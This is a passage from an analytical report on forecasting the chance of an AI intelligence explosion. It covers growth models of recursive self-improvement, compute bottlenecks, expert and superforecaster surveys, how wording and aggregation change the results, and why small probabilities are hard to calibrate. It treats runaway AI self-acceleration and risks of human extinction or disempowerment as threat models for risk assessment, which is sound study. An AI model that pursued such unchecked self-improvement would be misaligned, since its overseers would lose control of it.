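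Ord doesn't conclude that the slower kinds of growth are safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without a singularity. He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period, because whether one occurs depends on the whole path of growth. An $r$ above 1 today is evidence for continued acceleration, but $r$ could fall later. Eth and Davidson agree that $r$ must eventually reach zero as software approaches its physical limits, though they see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

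*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham, addresses the separate question of how strong the loop is now. Two of them, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, summarise the work in a research note for METR (2026). They split the loop into several effects and ask whether these are strong enough together for "self-sustaining acceleration". The most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

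So the economists can't say whether the loop already sustains itself, and they call their numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill give reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, such as too little data, too little computing power for training or experiments, or AI skills that help with algorithms but with little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think AI companies hold data that would narrow the uncertainty, and the paper lists which data would be useful to publish.

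### The case that the loop will fizzle

Many sceptics expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit recursive self-improvement. The effect of a shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is well above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more research labour. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

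Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computing power the companies used for research, they got 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would prevent one. Both estimates cover the same companies and years, so the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments.

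Tadepalli's result is vulnerable to this objection. His model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers, and he acknowledges that it omits experiments, potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. Including computing power for experiments raises the growth rate of research input, and he uses that higher rate as the top of his range. With that rate, his central estimate of efficiency returns would be 0.8 instead of 1.07.

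Fixed hardware could also make ideas run out faster. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers used to get new computers every year and could make the easy improvements that had just become possible at the larger scale. With no new hardware, they would have to keep looking for improvements where others had already looked.

In a September 2026 essay, which Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam argues from the current record that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short stretches of research. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, so the field would need exponentially more money and computing power to accelerate. He sees no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating. In a follow-up, he adds that large groups of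 AI agents achieve less than many people believe.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at research spending. According to Smith, they find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that an explosion is therefore less likely.

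These four arguments are not equally strong. Nearly everyone who uses a growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, which is what a positive $\beta$ means, and $\beta$ was positive in both worked cases above. Rising costs are evidence against an explosion only if they rise fast enough to push $r$ below 1, and many of the estimates above 1 come from years when research staff and spending were also rising. Naam's point about short tasks is better evidence about timing than about whether an explosion can happen, because AI's present share of the work is a poor guide to how fast that share is growing. His observation that progress hasn't sped up would be the strongest of the four, but METR's study of Anthropic, which relies on unpublished company data, contradicts it for at least one developer.

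Most replies to the compute objection concern experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If software progress made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Automated researchers could also catch errors before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from small models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments on small models may become less informative as the best models grow, which would partly offset the savings in compute.

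Dwarkesh Patel, in an argument that Smith also relays, compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems took about three years to go from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and let AI practise on problems whose answers can be checked. An automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a human and never stops could do about 50 times as much work in a week. This is a good argument that research labour will be plentiful, but it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu, because much of AI research, unlike a mathematical proof, can't be checked without training a new model.

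Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, question the assumption that computing power would stay fixed. In their model, better technology in one research sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change that result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This weakens the argument that a chip shortage would hold back AI progress indefinitely. It is a weaker reply to doubts that years of progress could happen within months, because more hardware takes time to build.

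### Two ways to misread a model

Tadepalli explicitly rejects treating the share of his draws that produced an explosion, 49%, as the probability of one. The share depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and different weights would have changed it. It is also conditional on his model being right, and the model leaves out experiments, full automation and most of what superhuman judgement might add. Finally, a draw counts as an explosion if growth would keep accelerating in the long run, even if that growth takes decades to become dramatic.

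The analyst can't put 49% in her register, then, and her own 2% does not contradict it. She could start from Eth and Davidson's estimate instead and supply the missing conditions. Suppose she thinks it 20% likely that AI will fully automate AI research early enough to matter. Given that, she puts an explosion at 40%, and given an explosion, she thinks it 25% likely to bring three years of progress within six months before her deadline. Then

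$$0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 2\%$$

These figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out cases where self-improvement fizzles out but is still fast enough to count as rapid. The calculation is otherwise valid because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps.

A common mistake is to multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an intelligence explosion requires five steps, and a forecaster considers each separately and gives it a 50% chance. The product is about 3%. But the steps may have a common cause. If AI turns out to be good at research, it will probably also be good at designing experiments and shortening training. The forecaster might then give the first step 50%, the second 80% if the first has happened, and each later step 90% if all the earlier ones have. The product is now 29%, about nine times as high.

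Tadepalli's results show the same effect. Multiplying the probabilities of the two conditions, 56% and 85%, gives just under 48%, while both hold in 49% of his draws. The gap is small because the conditions are only weakly linked. Both compare progress with the same growth in research staff, so slow staff growth makes both more likely to hold.

Multiplying separate probabilities can also give too high a number when one step makes another less likely. Eth and Davidson's loop has to keep $r$ above 1 while training runs get shorter. But a developer that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a training run can't use the same gain to train a better model, so the two conditions may each be likely on their own but much less likely together.

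A list of required steps also leaves out other routes to the same event. If training runs can't get shorter, developers might still make progress by building better tools around existing models, which requires no retraining. Feedback through hardware and the economy might also sustain the loop even if software alone can't. Suppose the analyst's 2% covers only the software route, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the event happens some other way if that route fails. Her total is then about 3%, instead of the 2% she would have entered.

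## Asking experts and forecasters

The growth models require the analyst to supply several probabilities herself, such as the chance that AI will fully automate AI research early enough to matter. Experts and forecasters may have better estimates, and several organisations have already asked them. But elicitation, the procedure for getting probabilities from people, strongly affects the result.

### A panel on a threefold speed-up

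The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) contains the published forecast closest to the analyst's event. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who are people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform.

The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over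 those six years, a round figure for illustration, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and the forecasters would have been estimating the probability of a millionfold increase within two years.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The analyst also gave 20% to a threefold speed-up, but she can't count the experts as agreeing with her, because the two estimates are for different events. The experts' speed-up has to last two years and hers six months. Theirs must also finish before 2029, while she allows until the end of 2031. On the other hand, theirs could come entirely from spending more on chips, while she requires AI to do at least half the work.

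There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two could have changed either median considerably. METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, and that some seem to have understood the speed-up differently from how the organisers meant it. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still cited the result as "an 8–20% chance". The two ends of that range are the medians of two small groups, not a margin of error. The paper also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast does not specify how fast AI would improve.

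The pilot is more useful for what it shows about the reasons behind the numbers. The forecasters also answered assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median then rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Good results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected them by 2027. The analyst should therefore look at month-long projects if she wants to know which test result would bring her advisers closer together.

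### Larger surveys and different questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and has asked them directly about an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 300 of them were asked about an intelligence explosion. They read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct".

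Other questions began from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated how likely explosive technological progress would be two years and thirty years later, and how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans by then. The medians have barely changed:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
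|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress two years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress thirty years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans two years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans thirty years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first row records researchers' views of an argument that assumes AI already does nearly all research and claims only that the loop *could* speed progress up tenfold. A researcher could call that argument broadly correct and still think the speed-up improbable, so the row doesn't show that AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not. The second row is closer to a forecast, but it is conditional on high-level machine intelligence. In the same survey, researchers gave such machines a 10%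 chance of being feasible by 2027. Multiplying that by the second row's 20% gives a 2% chance that they are feasible by then and that explosive progress follows within two years.

That 2% matches the analyst's figure only by coincidence. It combines answers from different groups of respondents, and it concerns technology in general rather than AI. It also leaves out any explosion that starts before machines can do every task, and AI systems might automate AI research well before they can do a plumber's job.

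AI Impacts collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous round. If they still gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of it, their forecast of an explosion would have moved closer as well.

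The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. The institute designed the fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports, the questions were about things that might accompany such a loop:

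- The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. (A new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.) The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.
- The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040.
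- By the end of 2032, the median expert thought it as likely as not that three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reported a value of $10 billion or more.
- Large data centres would draw 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

Anyone can check these forecasts later, which is an advantage over asking about an intelligence explosion, but it is much harder to turn them into a probability that an explosion will happen. Low hiring of beginners could result from an explosion, but also from a recession or a switch to contractors. The programming test is more relevant, since AI systems that can't write difficult code are unlikely to automate AI research. However, a system could pass the test and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

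*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI systems to go from assistants to autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that and when. Researchers at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at leading AI companies did. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually sustains itself without human intervention, and set no minimum speed. The interviews are a good source of arguments for the analyst to consider, but she can't treat 20 out of 25 as an 80% probability, because it only counts how many researchers were worried about a risk.

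The most recent of these surveys, by the online publication Cybernews, polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Its definition of recursive self-improvement again required little human involvement but no particular speed. About 26% said that this already exists, another 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. Nearly half of the respondents therefore thought a loop would exist by late 2028, but any of them could consistently have given the analyst's event a probability of 1%.

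### How the wording changes the number

The largest recorded effect of question wording comes from an experiment on extinction risk by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Grace and colleagues describe. College graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. When the question included the odds of some improbable events as examples, their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the other wording. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 5% into one in 20 million.

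The two formats probably push answers in opposite directions. Someone who has to give a percentage tends to think in whole numbers, so 1% feels like the smallest answer short of "impossible". Odds make it easy to write one in a million, but a list of rare events also suggests what sort of answer the organisers expect. A person who has just read about lightning strikes may give AI similar odds without thinking much about AI. An answer isn't more accurate just because it is lower or higher, but the experiment does show that many people have no firm number in mind for a risk like this and construct one from cues in the question. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be somewhat less susceptible to these cues because of their expertise and training with numbers.

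Smaller changes to the questions also affect researchers' answers, as the AI Impacts survey shows. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed time spans, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. An analyst with a fixed deadline would naturally ask "How likely is this by the end of 2031?", but she should expect that question to yield lower probabilities than "By what year is there a 10% chance?" would imply. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

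Asking researchers about every occupation instead of every task made a larger difference, moving the date for even odds from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and these concrete cases may have reminded them of difficulties. The analyst could see a similar gap if she asked about "an intelligence explosion" in one survey and "three years of progress in six months" in the next.

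Answers to a carefully worded question can still be misreported. LEAP described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI in 2030 and asked forecasters to predict what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% probability and corrected the wording after critics objected. The predicted share can differ from the scenario's probability. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that 2030 would look moderate, but with enough striking advances that 23% of the panel would call it rapid. It would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance of a world so transformed that the whole panel would call it rapid.

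Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticises the question for making people choose among these three scenarios. Someone who expects a future unlike any of them still has to pick the nearest one, so their answer looks like support for a scenario they may find implausible.

### Who answers, and why experts and superforecasters differ

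In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version, checked for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within every group, people with strong opinions about AI might still have been more willing to answer. The response rate fell to 10% for the 2024 edition. Portfolio also relays that the survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These staff see the most of any acceleration under way and may also be the most inclined to believe in it.

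Field and colleagues' sample was more strongly selected. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of them by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. This is a sensible way to find people who have thought about the question, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

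The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk is an extreme example of a self-selected group. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 40–60% range before the event. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Part of the difference may come from the later date, small changes to the wording and the use of ranges for the attendees' answers. But people who attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be more worried about it than most.

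Analysts consult superforecasters because of their record, but that record is on other questions, most of which had answers within a short time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the analyst has no strong reason to discard either group's forecasts.

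Superforecasters are not always more sceptical than experts. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, their median year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work) was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. Both groups' forecasts were made on the assumption that it would arrive before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

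The two groups are much further apart on harm. In the pilot on acceleration, they estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. According to METR, the experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects anyway.

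In March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two superforecasters and subject experts talked at length and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger question. The later pilot suggests why a crux for acceleration may not settle an argument about catastrophe. A question about month-long research projects came close to being a crux for the threefold speed-up, where the groups ended up 2.5 points apart. But they remained far apart on the damage even when assuming a tenfold speed-up. They disagree about how quickly the physical world can change and how well people respond to danger, and no test of an AI model can provide much evidence about either.

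Forecasters converge when they have solid evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Nobody can run a randomised trial of an intelligence explosion. The closest substitute is evidence about the early stages of recursive self-improvement, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how METR's report of November 2026 alarmed several prominent forecasters.

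### Combining five answers

Suppose the analyst puts her exact question to five people, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. (These answers are invented.) She can combine them in at least three ways:

| Method | Result | If the highest answer were 90% | If the lowest were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 10.6% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.7% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

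The median is the middle answer. One eccentric or careless respondent can't shift it much, which helps when some people may have misread the question. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried person is. If that person raises their estimate from 40% to 90% after seeing confidential data, a median of 2% stays the same.

The mean reflects such a person's answer. If the analyst believes that exactly one of the five has the right probability and has no idea which, she should use the mean, because it gives each a one-in-five chance of being right. Its weakness is that high answers dominate. The 40% answer contributes 8 of the 10.6 percentage points, and without it the mean would be 3.3%. The mean also barely changes if someone answers one in a million instead of 0.1%, though 0.1% is a thousand times as large.

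For the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst first turns each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. She then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

$$\left(\frac{0.1}{99.9}\times\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{2}{98}\times\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{40}{60}\right)^{1/5}\approx 0.0273,\qquad \frac{0.0273}{1.0273}\approx 2.7\%$$

This method treats differences as ratios, which suits small probabilities, where the step from 0.1% to 1% can matter as much as the step from 1% to 10%. It also handles new evidence well. If a test result triples everyone's odds, the combined odds triple too, while the odds implied by the mean probability only about double. However, the method is very sensitive to extremely low estimates. A single estimate of one in a million lowers the result to 0.7%, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero, whatever the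 other four estimates are.

The choice between median and mean also matters for published surveys. In 2023, AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a journalist could correctly quote either. For questions about dates, the organisers must first fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement.

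If the analyst records only a combined figure, she loses the spread of her advisers' answers, and no formula can recover it. Her five advisers' answers have a mean of 10.6%, the same as if all five had said 10.6%. If they had, she could plan around that figure with some confidence that they agreed. But one adviser thinks the event 400 times as likely as another does, so at least one of them is badly wrong. A minister who sees only "2%" or only "10.6%" won't know about this disagreement. The register should therefore give the lowest and highest answers beside the combined figure, along with the main reason for each.

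### Running an elicitation

A small government office can run its own elicitation in a few weeks. The Delphi method is a good model, because people first answer anonymously, then see one another's reasoning and revise. Researchers at MIT used it with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior official to contradict a famous professor. For the analyst's event, the procedure could go as follows:

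1. Write the question with its baseline, duration, cause and deadline. Have two outsiders explain in their own words what would count as a "yes", and rewrite it if they disagree.
2. Invite people who are likely to differ, such as staff of AI companies, academic researchers, economists and superforecasters. Record how many refused.
3. Collect the first answers privately, with a written reason for each. Let people answer below 1%. Ask for the probability as a percentage and, later in the questionnaire, as odds. If someone's two answers conflict, send both back and ask which one the person would stand by.
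4. Ask about the steps as well as the whole, for example the chance of a factor of 3 and then the chance of a factor of 6 given a factor of 3. Point out any answers that contradict each other.
5. Circulate the numbers and reasons without names, and hold a discussion about the largest disagreement. Ask each side what evidence would change its mind.
6. Collect revised answers privately. Nobody should have to move towards the middle.
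7. Record every answer, before and after, with the date and the exact wording. Report the median and the geometric mean of the odds beside the full range, and put the same question to the same people again when one of the pieces of evidence they named in step 5 turns up.

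## Why small probabilities are hard to calibrate

The analyst now has her own estimate of 2% and a wide spread of estimates from her advisers. Ideally she would check how often events happen when people like her give them a 2% chance. She can't do that for intelligence explosions, because there has never been one, and she would learn surprisingly little even from a long record of forecasts about other rare events.

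### Scoring a forecast

Researchers measure calibration by grouping forecasts that gave the same probability and comparing that probability with the share of the forecast events that happened. *Calibeating* (2022) defines the calibration score as the average squared gap between the two. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a 1% probability and 30 of them happen, the gap is 0.02 and its square is 0.0004.

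A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while a second says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second forecaster's predictions don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes the two by averaging $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

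The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events very lightly. If the true probability is $q$, forecasting $p$ instead of $q$ worsens the expected score by $(p-q)^2$. Saying 1% when the truth is 3% therefore worsens it by only 0.0004, the same as saying 48% when the truth is 50%. A worse mistake can even get a better score. *The problem with the Brier score* warns that the score encourages people to predict very small or zero probabilities, because it barely penalizes a forecaster who calls a rare event impossible.

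The logarithmic score is stricter. Its penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so anyone who says 0% about an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. When the true probability is 3%, the average extra penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0009 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0132 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
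| 7% | 0.0016 | 0.0154 |

If the true probability is 3%, a forecast of "impossible" gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 7%. The Brier score also gives the same expected penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is 3% as for saying 48% when it is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first penalty is about 16 times the second, which is closer to how a government would see the two errors.

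Neither score helps much with a single forecast. If the true probability is 3%, the event doesn't happen 97 times in 100, and each time a forecaster who said 1% gets a better score on both measures than one who said 3%. Even with 30 such questions, there is a 40% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said 1% still scores better.

### How many questions it would take

Suppose one forecaster says 1% about every event on a long list, another says 3%, and 3% is correct. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour 3%: it is the probability of those results if 3% is right, divided by their probability if 1% is right. Each event that happens triples the ratio. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows per question by

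$$0.03\,\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01}+0.97\,\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99}\approx 0.0132$$

This is the same 0.0132 as in the table, because the logarithmic score adds up the same evidence. A ratio of 20 is reasonably strong evidence, and $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, so reaching that ratio takes about 230 independent questions if 3% is correct and about 325 if 1% is correct. Luck still matters a great deal. In 230 questions at a true rate of 3%, about seven events should happen, but there is an 18% chance of four or fewer, in which case the results would slightly favour the forecaster who said 1%.

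The analyst has only one question. If the event has not happened by the end of 2031, the likelihood ratio will favour 1% over 3% by a factor of 1.02. Waiting for 230 consecutive five-year periods would take 1,150 years. She could add other rare events, such as coups or pandemics, but she would then be measuring how well she forecasts coups and pandemics. More questions about AI would help less than the same number of independent questions, because one unexpectedly good model can turn a dozen answers to "yes" at once.

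Seismologists also struggle to calibrate small probabilities, though they have more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses simulations with a true probability of one in a thousand and between 2,000 and 20,000 cases to see how often a score can tell two forecasts apart. As the paper notes, anyone can run this check before the observations arrive. For a one-off event like rapid recursive self-improvement, the check shows in advance that the outcome will not be enough to tell which forecast was better.

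A base rate, the frequency of an event in past records, would avoid the problem. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put the yearly risk that an American dies in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, based on records from 1970 to 2007. An official can use that number without relying on anyone's judgement. The paper distinguishes such risks from those of unique events, which have no past record.

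### How well people forecast rare and distant events

Psychological research on rare events suggests that the analyst's 2% estimate could be too high. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of very likely ones. But this is an average over many kinds of question, and it may not hold for the most extreme ones. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are calibrated in the ordinary sense but unreliable about extremes. A superforecaster's good record on questions near 50% is therefore weak evidence that their 2% estimate is reliable.

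The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. One reason is that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can therefore keep an excellent record until the event that matters most occurs.

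Long-range forecasts are harder to study because the outcomes take so long to arrive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as a bad fit for existential risk, because people learn slowly whether they were right and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, AI forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. That is mildly encouraging, but two years is much shorter than the analyst's five.

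A forecaster also can't just adopt the long-run views of whoever has been most accurate so far. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate.

### Has AI progress been faster than forecast?

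An analyst could correct for forecasters' errors if they always ran in the same direction. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the tournament. Language models did much better than participants expected on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

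The medal forecast is the one in this record most like the analyst's own, because it gave a small probability to a striking AI achievement, and the achievement happened. Still, a few of the events to which people give 2% should happen. The four outcomes also had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

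Forecasters underestimated AI progress in other contests too. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model did far better. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in the 2023 contest, but Steinhardt's own were not. The results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

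The expert panel LEAP has also forecast too low so far, though the evidence is thin. It forecast a score of 14% on the hard programming test, and a model soon scored 33%. But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the gap was about three problems. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, and the new one solved five. In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

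A different group did better. In a survey for 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its posts on X, forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
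| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey respondents already expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better than humans by 2030. Their forecasts of test scores were about right, though they clearly underestimated the score on Cybench and overestimated the one on SWE-bench Verified by less. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every test score and badly underestimated revenue.

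The errors also change direction between studies. Prieto examined 69 questions from the Metaculus tournament and found no bias overall. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. Good's failed forecast of an ultraintelligent machine was a far larger overestimate than any of these. The record supports raising the forecasts that sceptical panels make about AI test scores, but not the claim that everyone always underestimates AI.

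### From test scores to an explosion

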